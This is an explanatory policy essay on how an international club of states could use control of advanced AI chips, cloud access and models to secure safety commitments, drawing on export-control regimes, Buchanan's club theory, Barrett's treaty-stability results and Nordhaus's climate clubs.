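# Designing membership tiers for an international compute governance club

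## AI chips, clubs of states and supplier regimes

A compute governance club is a group of states that limit outsiders' access to advanced AI chips and share access among themselves, on condition that each member follows agreed safety rules. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. No such club with safety as its purpose exists yet, but there are partial versions in American export rules for AI chips, a number of proposals, and Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chip supply chains. A designer of a full club would have to decide which states belong and on what terms. States differ widely in what they make, what they need and how far others trust them, so the designer would probably sort them into tiers, meaning classes of states with the same obligations, benefits and voting rights.

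### Why chips are a possible point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and send across a border unseen. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, sell, ship and install. A state that wants a hundred thousand of them also needs a very large building and as much electricity as a town uses.

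Chips are physical objects, so outsiders can count them roughly, which nobody could do for copies of an algorithm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates who owns how many by combining Nvidia's earnings statements with analysts' figures and the capital spending of the big cloud companies. This estimate is no substitute for a register, since it misses some owners and has thin coverage before 2023. A club would need a much finer count, site by site, and could get one only with help from sellers and owners.

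AI chip production runs through several chokepoints, stages that one or a few firms or states dominate. Counting chips would be of little use if hundreds of firms in dozens of states could make them.

American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, a Californian company, make up most of the world's AI compute. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored graphic that covers five designers, put Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million "H100 equivalents", or 65.5 percent of the five firms' total. The unit expresses each chip's peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100 processor. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000 and Amazon with 221,000. China's Huawei, the only designer on the list from outside the United States, shipped 132,000, or about 3 percent.

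None of the four American designers owns a factory that could make these chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a plant that manufactures for other firms. For advanced AI chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, whose leading plants are mostly in Taiwan. Estimates of its market share depend on which companies are counted. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 73 percent of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026. The market research firm TrendForce put its share at 69.9 percent for the whole of 2025, up from 64.4 percent a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026); Samsung of South Korea came second with about a tenth of TSMC's revenue. IDC (2026), another research firm, expects 44 percent for 2026, using a wider definition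 of the industry that includes companies making chips of their own design. All of these figures include old and simple chips alongside AI processors, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the AI chips that would matter to a club.

TSMC's hold on AI chip manufacturing may loosen. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest manufacturing generation, known as 2 nanometres, to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was due only in the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were processors for laptops and phones, and Samsung is still working to raise the share of usable chips it gets from each wafer, so neither firm has yet taken TSMC's place in AI. China's largest foundry, SMIC, ranked third in the second quarter with record revenue, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports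 that it is closing the gap with Samsung.

Leading foundries depend in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and their light sources from an ASML plant in San Diego, so the German and US governments can also influence this stage.

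The remaining chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package, and capacity for this step has also been short. IDC reports that TSMC has raised its packaging target to 125,000 wafers a month.

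A handful of governments, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could together decide where nearly all advanced AI chips go. It is much less clear that any one of them could do so alone. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have the United States work with partner states to extend American restrictions to their exports of chipmaking equipment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites American observers who expect this effort to fail unless the United States returns to negotiating with those partners. China has a chokepoint further up the supply chain, in critical minerals, and has already used export controls on them in response to American chip controls and tariffs.

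Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Most of them rent out computing time over the internet, so a customer can use a great deal of compute without any chips entering its country. A club that tracked only chip shipments would miss this remote use.

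### Public goods, club goods and the designer's problem

Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lower risk of a worldwide AI accident is a public good. If a dozen states make their developers test dangerous systems before release, and this makes a catastrophe less likely, every country is safer, including those that signed no agreement.

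A club good is a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. An example from AI is a standing right to buy advanced chips without applying for a licence each time. Members share this permission rather than the chips themselves, which do not quite fit the definition because a processor in one data centre is of no use to another.

Safety rules place definite burdens on the state that adopts them, which may have to slow down a domestic company, open data centres to inspectors, or pay officials to chase smugglers. Most of the benefit goes to other states, and a state that stays out while others comply gets nearly all of it without these burdens. Every government can work this out, and if enough of them stay out, there is no safety to share. Tying the public good to a benefit that members can withhold changes each government's incentives in a way that appeals to the common interest do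 not. AI chips are the obvious candidate for that benefit because so few states control the supply.

Offering chips in return for safety commitments attracts governments that want the chips but hardly care about safety. These governments will comply as little as they can get away with.

A club is *stable* when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, so its membership stays the same. Stability doesn't show that a club is worthwhile, because a club that had no obligations for its members could be stable without making anyone safer.

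A threat or promise is *credible* when the state that made it would still want to carry it out once the moment came. Suppose the rules say that a member that hides a large data centre from inspectors must lose its supply of chips. If the exporting states enforced this, their firms would lose sales and their governments would lose some goodwill, perhaps with an ally, and the offender knows it. Promises of supply can also be doubted, because a government that offers chips for ten years may change its mind in two. SIPRI writes that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade negotiations with China, while China has imposed controls suddenly, and at times withdrawn them quickly, without a clear technical justification. SIPRI thinks both habits risk eroding the trust that any joint scheme needs. A state deciding whether to admit inspectors this year in return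 for chips next year would have good reason to consider that record.

### The supplier regimes

The nearest working precedents are the supplier regimes, informal groups of exporting states that coordinate their export controls. There have been five of note.

| Regime | Founded | Purpose | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) | 1949–50 | Keep strategic goods and technology from the Communist states | None now; 17 states when they agreed to end it (it closed in 1994) |
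| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75 | Keep nuclear exports out of weapons programmes | 48 governments |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Keep exports from contributing to chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the European Union |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Limit the spread of missiles and drones that can carry weapons of mass destruction | 35 states |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses | 42 states |

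The Nuclear Suppliers Group has two dates here because the sources disagree. SIPRI gives 1975; Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, gives 1974; and the group itself says it was established in 1975 but lists seven governments as participants from 1974. The sources agree that the group was a response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that states could misuse technology they had received for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group began in a similar way. The teaching unit *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* recounts that UN investigators looking into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War found evidence that both sides had illicitly obtained ingredients from Western states. In both cases, the suppliers organised only after goods from their own countries had contributed to the harm.

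None of the five regimes rests on a treaty. COCOM was the least formal. It could not enforce its decisions, and its members had no legal duty to follow them. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written founding agreement had ever existed. The four surviving regimes publish their guidelines, which bind members only politically.

A regime's rules take effect through national law. The members first agree by consensus on an entry in a common control list, usually with technical thresholds that exclude ordinary goods. Each government then writes the entry into its own regulations. A firm that wants to export the item applies to its own authorities for a licence, and they alone decide. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on licences and has no mechanism for limiting supply. The Australia Group (2026) likewise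 leaves licensing and enforcement under the "sovereign control" of its participants, and the MTCR has no provisions for checking compliance. Governments coordinate their decisions mainly by exchanging information. A government that refuses a licence notifies the others, and in most regimes they undertake to consult it before approving the same sale.

The arrangement is cheap and lets governments take part without giving up any authority. But a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, which Brockmann cites, found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were failing to share even basic information. Changing a control list also often takes two to four years, longer than a generation of AI chips stays the most advanced on the market.

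A deeper difference between these regimes and the proposed compute club is that the regimes offer their members very little that outsiders cannot have. The MTCR's partners have affirmed that membership does not entitle anyone to technology from another partner, and its guidelines treat exports to partners and non-partners alike. Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, described the arrangement's control lists in *General Debate Statement* as "a public good, accessible to all interested countries". Members do get a few club goods, chiefly confidential information about suspicious buyers and a say in what goes on the lists, but these are modest compared with a supply of advanced chips.

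The Office of Technology Assessment attributed COCOM's early cohesion to American economic leverage over allies recovering from the Second World War. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. A later American law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to any country that exported forbidden goods to the Communist states, but the United States never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the leverage was weakening. Yet COCOM lasted almost four more decades, and its European and Japanese members still thought it useful in the late 1970s, so American aid cannot have been the only thing that kept them in. When the Cold War ended, the members decided that a committee aimed at the East had lost its basis and, by the Wassenaar Arrangement's account, agreed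 in November 1993 to replace it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, has the remit closest to AI chips of the four existing regimes, but it has not become the place where states control them. American restrictions on advanced semiconductors for China, which began in 2018, often went beyond the regimes' lists. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records that Russia, a member, has blocked several additions to Wassenaar's list since 2022, and that a growing number of states have responded by adopting the proposed controls on their own. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. Wassenaar's membership also matches the chip supply chain poorly. The 42 states named in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, but not China or Taiwan.

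## Deciding which benefits the club can offer and withhold

Economists who study club goods usually start from James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which uses the example of a swimming pool. Few families can afford a pool alone, so several build one together. Each family that joins lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep admitting families until the saving from one more is no longer worth the extra crowding.

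Suppose the pool costs $10,000 a year, split equally among N families, and each family's presence reduces every family's enjoyment by the equivalent of $4 a year. Each family's yearly total for fees and crowding is 10,000/N + 4N dollars. The total is $500 with 25 families, mostly from fees, and also $500 with 100 families, mostly from crowding. It is lowest with 50 families, at $400. Buchanan also let the size of the pool vary. A bigger pool suits more families, so the club has to choose the number of members and the size of the pool together.

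A chip registry or a laboratory for testing AI models costs a lot to set up but little more for each additional state that uses it. Chips are harder to share because factories can make only so many in a year, so a new member's order raises prices or lengthens the wait for everyone else. How much that matters depends on who joins. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. All other states together took the remaining 18 percent or so, and most of them could join at their present level of buying with little effect on American companies. A state planning enormous data centres would affect them much more.

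Safety is a public good, so one state's benefit from it doesn't reduce another's. On safety grounds alone, the club should admit every state whose developers could cause a catastrophe. Buchanan's method therefore limits membership for chips but not for safety, and gives no single best size for a compute club. The club could resolve this by binding many states to its rules while giving only some of them a strong claim on the chips.

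Two of Buchanan's simplifying assumptions also fail here. He treated members as alike, but in a compute club a few states supply the chips and the rest buy them. The buyers pay the market price for their chips, so the burden that membership places on them is following the rules. He also assumed that excluding outsiders costs nothing, but a compute club would lose sales and have to pay officials to catch smugglers.

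### Six possible benefits

| Benefit | Who controls it | Can the club deny it to outsiders? | Does one member's use leave less for others? | How fast does the advantage fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly the United States, Taiwan and South Korea | Mostly, though some get through | Yes | Over a few years, as newer chips overtake them |
| Chipmaking tools | Mainly the Netherlands, the United States and Japan | Yes, for the most advanced | Yes, while output is limited | Slowly; probably not before 2030 for the most advanced |
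| Cloud access | Mainly American companies, under American law | Yes, if providers know their customers | Yes | As fast as the chips behind it |
| Frontier models | Mainly American developers | Only while the model files stay secret | Copying, no; running, yes | In three or four months |
| Security help | Governments and AI developers | Private warnings, yes; published repairs, no | Information, no; experts' time, yes | In days or weeks for a warning, years for trained staff |
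| A vote on standards | The existing members | Yes | Each new vote dilutes the others | Not while the club controls something scarce |

A club that may have to punish its members also needs to know whether it can take a benefit back. It can't easily do that with chips, because a member that breaks the rules keeps those already in its data centres and the club can refuse only future deliveries. Losing access to newer chips is still a serious loss. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If that is right, a state stuck with the older chips would need about five times the electricity to do the same work.

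Excluding countries from access to chips largely works, although some chips are smuggled. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At Epoch AI's assumed price of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 processor, $3 billion would buy about 75,000 chips, or fewer after the smugglers' margin, compared with the estimated 5.9 million chips Nvidia will sell in 2026.

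Chipmaking tools are easier to deny. The most advanced lithography machines are huge, have only a few buyers, and need constant attention from the maker's engineers. Epoch AI doubts that China's own efforts to build such machines will succeed before 2030. But the club should rarely offer these tools as a reward, because few states have an industry that could use them, and a member that learned to make its own advanced chips would need the club much less.

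Renting out compute is the safest way for a supplier to share it. The hardware stays in a country the club trusts, and the provider can see who is using it and roughly how much, and can close an account on the day a member breaks the rules. The customer's government has reason to dislike these same features, because a foreign company would operate the machines running its public services, and a foreign government could order that company to switch them off. Many governments would probably accept fewer chips if they could keep them in their own country.

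A member could receive a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, in two ways. The developer can run the model on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, which lets the developer monitor, slow down or stop the service. Or the developer can hand over the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A state that has the weights can copy them without limit and keep them after it leaves the club. Sharing the weights doesn't leave anyone else with fewer, but running a model takes chips, so heavy users of a hosted model compete for the same machines.

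Security help could mean protecting data centres from spies, defending against biological attack or warning members early about software flaws. AI has made early warnings more valuable. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, a freely downloadable model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. A member that heard of such flaws first could protect itself in time. But the club would be unwise to withhold many of these warnings from outsiders, since an attack that spreads among unprotected outsiders can also reach members.

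Suppliers can give new members a vote on standards without giving up any chips, but each new vote dilutes their influence. When a club grows from ten votes to twenty, each original member's share halves, and if decisions need consensus, every newcomer can block them. States would want a vote for as long as the club controls a scarce supply. A vote is also awkward to withdraw, because the other voters have to agree.

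### What the proposals would trade

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes the best-known bargain. Each member would hold the frontier developers on its territory to common safety standards for catastrophic risks only. Members would also help keep high-risk AI systems from non-members, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. In return, the states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, above all with members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among options such as subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash. Members that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of both hardware and software.

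In O'Keefe's view, the benefits have to be generous, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions, but a state must not be able to collect chips and model weights, leave, and keep them. This is a reason to prefer benefits that a supplier can stop, as most of those on O'Keefe's list are. In the plan, chips are mainly something to withhold from offenders and outsiders.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the chips at the centre. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a new International AI Agency would check how well each state regulates its frontier developers, and only states that passed could import state-of-the-art chips. Belfield would build up to this in four phases:

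1. Suppliers give every advanced chip a unique identity and report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin.
2. A chain of custody records who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips.
4. The supplier states refuse large quantities of advanced chips to any state outside the agency's system.

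Belfield thought the plan was practical because few suppliers would have to take part. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

The third phase could partly solve O'Keefe's problem of members that leave with their chips. One feature Belfield discusses is a small extra processor that needs a regularly renewed electronic certificate. If the certificate isn't renewed, the chip slows down or stops, so a supplier could disable the chips of a member that had left, much as a cloud provider closes an account. These features still needed research when Belfield wrote. A government that worries about foreign control of its cloud services would probably worry about such a chip too.

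O'Keefe would offer members things they don't have, whereas Belfield would offer them permission to buy advanced chips. The value of that permission depends on what a state can already buy. A state that American rules already shut out would gain access, as Belfield points out about China, which the 2024 controls cut off from advanced chips altogether. A state that already buys freely would have to accept conditions on access it used to have without them. Belfield expected large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent this, and critics to object to a division between haves and have-nots, as they do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

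Other writing on AI benefit sharing distinguishes benefits that leave the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, like cash or supervised use of a model, from those that change it, like unsupervised use of the best models or a real say in how developers build the next ones. This distinction can help the club decide how much to offer. The first kind might persuade an ally to stop dangerous systems from spreading through its territory. A state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme would want more, since it would have little left to bargain with if the promised benefits didn't arrive.

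### Whether access to chips will stay valuable

Belfield accepted that withholding chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less compute, but judged in 2024 that smuggling was small and that a full Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. Whether that judgement still holds matters for every bargain over chip access, because the club's strength depends on the *access premium*, which is how much more a state gains from the club's chips than from the best supply it could get outside.

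Huawei is the most likely outside supplier, but it is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's number. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. In one common kind of arithmetic, its latest model, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's total output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei at under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

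Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's chip production for now. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the company to use up its foreign stockpile this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable memory as Huawei's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

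Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei will almost certainly not close the gap by 2030, even after taking into account the faster chip timetable it presented in September 2026. They expect it to remain about four years behind. Their estimates rely on modelling because Huawei doesn't publish its memory supplies, but the gap is so wide that they could be off by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion.

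A small state might still find Huawei's chips good enough. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 is priced at about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and its better software probably widens the gap in practice. But the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per second for each dollar, and memory speed is the limiting factor for some AI work. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would equal 88,000 H100s, a large number for most countries though a very small share of the world's supply. China would have to give up those chips, but exports are a real possibility, since The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei is exploring.

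Cheaper AI is a bigger threat to the premium. Researchers at Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could get 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the early drop may reflect shrinking profit margins rather than a smaller need for chips.

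Test scores are also an imperfect guide to what useful work costs, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. Even so, a state that wants one fixed service, such as a good translator for its ministries, will need far fewer chips for it each year. If the fall in price came entirely from needing less hardware, a job that takes 1,000 chips today would take fewer than 80 a year from now. The club therefore can't count on chips to keep such a state in the club for long. Dangerous abilities will also need fewer chips each year, so withholding chips can delay an outsider's use of a given harmful ability but will seldom prevent it for good.

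Outsiders don't have to build the models themselves either, because they can download open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best of these and counts the days back to when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

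Both figures compare only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag isn't obviously shrinking, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and Ergo was 175 days behind. But a lead of three or four months is too short to be worth years of inspections. If the club offered its members only the use of the best public models, most governments could do nearly as well by waiting a few months.

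Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they look, because frontier developers are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. Club members would benefit from those cuts and would also have the newest models. But this is a better reason for confidence in the frontier companies' business than in a compute club, because an outsider's free model may be adequate even when a member's is better and cheaper to run.

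A stronger reason to expect chips to keep their value is that people are finding far more for AI to do. AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, calling on a model again and again as they work. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), agents now account for most of the computing that companies use to run AI for customers, and in April 2026 businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT. A state with few chips can download the same open-weight model as everyone else, but it can run only a few copies. Free models may therefore make chips more valuable, because a government that has the model needs only the hardware to use it.

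The supply of compute is growing fast, but demand still seems to be ahead. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew even faster, by 4.6 times in a year. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

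When the cost of each task falls, the need for chips falls only if the number of tasks grows more slowly than the cost drops. If costs fall 13-fold while people give AI twenty times as much to do, they need about 50% more chips. It is uncertain whether use will keep growing faster than costs fall, since agents have been in heavy use for only about a year. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made over two years could run tens or hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, possibly more than the number of workers in the United States. If there were not enough useful work for these agents, the access premium would shrink.

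For now, the evidence suggests that the premium is large for some states and close to zero for others. A government with modest needs could run a slightly older open model on a few thousand Huawei chips, and would have little reason to let inspectors in. A government that wants to run millions of agents or train its own frontier models will have to rely on the club's suppliers until about 2030. Fortunately, these are also the states whose developers most need watching. The club would have much less influence over people who misuse small, cheap models, like the one that broke into Firefox.

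The club would also have to choose between promising a fixed amount of compute and promising a share of each year's output. Suppose it guaranteed a member the equivalent of 50,000 H100s a year. If new supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the guaranteed share of the world's new compute would fall to less than a sixth of its original size after two years, and the member would have less and less to lose by leaving. A guaranteed share of each year's output would keep its value better, but the suppliers would be promising chips that nobody has designed yet.

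## Calculating whether states would join and stay

A member thinking of leaving a club compares what it has now with what it would have outside while the others carried on without it. For a club of equal states, let M(k) be what each member gets when there are k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The club is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving:

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)

It is *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining:

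O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

The numbers in brackets differ because a state that joins or leaves also changes the size of the club. When states are unequal, each has to pass the test with its own payoffs.

Economists first devised the test for price cartels (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*). A firm that leaves a cartel can undercut its old partners while they keep prices high, much as a state that leaves a safety agreement still benefits from the care that others take. Most later work is about cutting pollution, which, like safety, is costly for each state but benefits them all. *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) distinguishes stability from *profitability*, which means that every member does at least as well as it would without an agreement. An agreement can be profitable for every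 member and still collapse, because each would do even better by leaving while the others stay.

### Why agreements on a public good stay small or shallow

*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that stable agreements exist but that only a few countries join them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) similarly found, using two different models, that when many countries share a resource, a treaty that no outside body can enforce does little better than no treaty.

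The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization works through one of Barrett's examples, in which ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. If a country cuts q units and all ten cut Q in total, that country's net benefit is 10Q − 0.125q². A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains. Treaty members also count the gains to one another, so each of k members cuts 40k units.

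| Members | Each member cuts | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

A member of a four-country treaty gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 as an outsider to the remaining three-country treaty, so it leaves. A member of a three-country treaty gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. The largest treaty that lasts therefore has three members, and it achieves only about 12 percent of what the ten countries could gain by cooperating fully.

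The three countries stay together only because, if one left, the other two would cut pollution less. This punishment is credible because the remaining two would then want to cut less. But it is too weak to hold a large treaty together. A country that leaves the ten-country treaty saves 19,800 in costs and loses 7,200 because the world cuts less pollution.

Other assumptions about costs give other sizes. Grabisch and colleagues report that the classic models typically produce two or three members, and never more than four when costs and benefits follow the quadratic curves that most economists use. Barrett found cases in which many countries sign, but only where full cooperation would hardly improve on no cooperation. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that an agreement can be large, and can grow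 over time, if its members cooperate only partly. A compute club that asked only for a list of large data centres might attract many members without offering any chips, but one that asked states to hold back their own companies probably would not.

Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking the public good to a club good, such as joint research whose results stay mostly among the members. They note that joint research gives members an edge over competitors, and that the edge shrinks as more countries share it, so at some point the members may want to stop admitting others. The world then has three groups: members, countries that prefer to stay out, and countries that would like to join but can't. The same could happen with chips, since every new member's orders lengthen the queue for them. Such a club fails the test of external stability, but its membership doesn't change, because the members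 control admission.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) gives the best-known calculation of how much exclusion is needed to hold a large agreement together. Members of the proposed club keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed target, through a tax or any other method. To make staying out expensive, they also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into making them.

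Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. For each combination, a computer searched for a stable club by picking groups of regions at random and checking whether they would all gain by changing their membership status together. This test is stricter than the one above, which allows only one state to move at a time, but 38 of the 44 combinations still produced a stable result.

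| Target price per ton of CO₂ | Emissions cut if all regions join | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | None without a tariff; all 15 at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | None without a tariff; 9 at 1%; all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | None without a tariff; about 3 at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | None without a tariff; about 4 at 9%; still not all at 10% |

The decimal averages behind "about 3" and "about 4" come from unstable cases, in which regions kept joining and leaving without settling.

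Nordhaus's figures for the United States show how the tariff works. Suppose the target is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would also let it avoid $15.6 billion a year in losses from other members' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion a year from its own tariffs on the countries still outside. Overall, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining than staying out.

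The club fails at a carbon price target of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. Most countries would rather pay the tariff, and because the club has so few members, they have to pay it in few markets. At mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target.

Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with no penalty for staying out. Every run ended with no cooperation. This matches what happened to the treaty, but the model leaves out domestic politics, so the match doesn't prove that the lack of a penalty was the cause.

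In *Climate Club Futures*, Nordhaus (2021) extends the single-period 2015 model to many periods and finds that deep emissions cuts need both trade penalties and rapid progress in clean technology. Without that progress, deep cuts cost more than countries will accept, even under penalties. Cheap technology alone isn't enough either, because countries still leave the work to one another. The nearest equivalent for a compute club would be less burdensome ways to comply, such as inspection methods that don't expose a company's secrets or interrupt its work. Better inspection technology would let the club require more of its members without offering them more chips.

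### From tariffs to chips

Several proposals for AI already include a penalty like Nordhaus's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and colleagues for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would certify that states meet common standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. As in the climate model, the loss from being outside has to exceed the net cost of following the rules, so stricter rules need a bigger loss.

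A modest tariff makes money for the country that imposes it, so members in Nordhaus's model are willing to carry out the threat. Most sanctions, however, hurt the sender as well, as Nordhaus acknowledges. Refusing to sell chips is one of these, because the seller loses the sale, but the size of the loss depends on the market. While orders exceed production, as they seem to at present, the seller can sell the chips to another customer and loses almost nothing. If the industry built too many factories, each refusal would leave chips unsold, and companies would press their governments to relent. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, worried that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility even for climate policy.

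Chips also have substitutes from outside the club. A state refused Nvidia's chips can buy some of Huawei's, while an exporter shut out of the American and European markets can't easily find two others of the same size. Nordhaus's model has no such rival supplier, and the example below is mostly about what adding one changes.

The climate club's tariff penalty is weak at the start because it depends on how much of the world's trade the members control. But a compute club could have most of its leverage on its first day if it included the few governments that control nearly all the supply of advanced chips.

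### An invented club of ten states

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten equal states can each follow a set of safety rules at a cost of 10. Each state that complies makes all ten safer, itself included, which is worth 2 to each. If all ten comply, each gets 20 in safety at a cost of 10, so each is 10 better off than if none complied.

A state that stops complying saves 10 and loses the 2 it gained from its own compliance, so it is better off by 8, however many of the other nine states comply. Without exclusion, all ten therefore leave. In Barrett's example, a three-country treaty holds because the remaining members reduce their effort when one leaves, which slightly punishes the leaver. The remaining members don't do that here, so even a three-country treaty is impossible.

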